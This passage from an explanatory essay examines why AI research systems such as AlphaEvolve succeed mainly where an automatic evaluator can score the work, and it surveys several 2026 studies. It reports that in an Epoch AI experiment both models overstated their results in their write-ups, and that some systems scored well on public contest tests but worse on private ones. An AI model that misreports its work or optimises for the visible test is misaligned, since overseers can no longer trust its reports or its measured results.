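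The successful cases fit the first half of this explanation, since a computer can count the multiplications in a matrix algorithm and check a formal proof. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve's record is therefore poor evidence for the second half, because its successes will always be on problems that a computer can score, whether or not its language model could also do well on others.

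The 3-SAT result fits this pattern less well. Lean can confirm a finished proof but can't score a promising approach, so the model had to pursue its idea for a long time without a measure of progress. Models can therefore sometimes work towards a new idea without intermediate tests, as long as the final result can be checked.

AI often fails even where success is easy to recognise. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They include a method that multiplies n×n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n^2.79 when AlphaEvolve's 48-step method is applied repeatedly. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. Proofs for the rest would have been just as easy to check, although some of those problems may be far beyond anyone's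 present abilities.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, avoided that difficulty by choosing a problem that people had recently solved. It asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Success could be measured by training a model with each method and comparing the results. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

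A clear measure of success was therefore not enough. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so a missing idea can't have been the only obstacle. Another may be that experiments in training a model are slow and expensive, and their results depend partly on chance, whereas AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs. Epoch AI's experiment involved a single research problem and can't separate these causes.

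An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. Some of the contest problems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied had public tests, which guided the search, and private ones, which determined the final result. Two of the four systems did well on the public tests but worse on the private ones for at least 30% of the problems the researchers checked. Lattner saw a similar fault in the AI-written compiler.

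In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied work that has no automatic score. They gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. This fits the second half of Lattner's explanation, though the study covered only two questions, and the judges had already worked out their own answers.

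AlphaEvolve's evaluator can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grade to the score. The search can then optimize for these qualities, but the grade reflects what the model has learned to rate highly. For a new compiler architecture, a program could measure how fast the compiled code runs, but not how easily engineers will be able to extend the compiler in five years.
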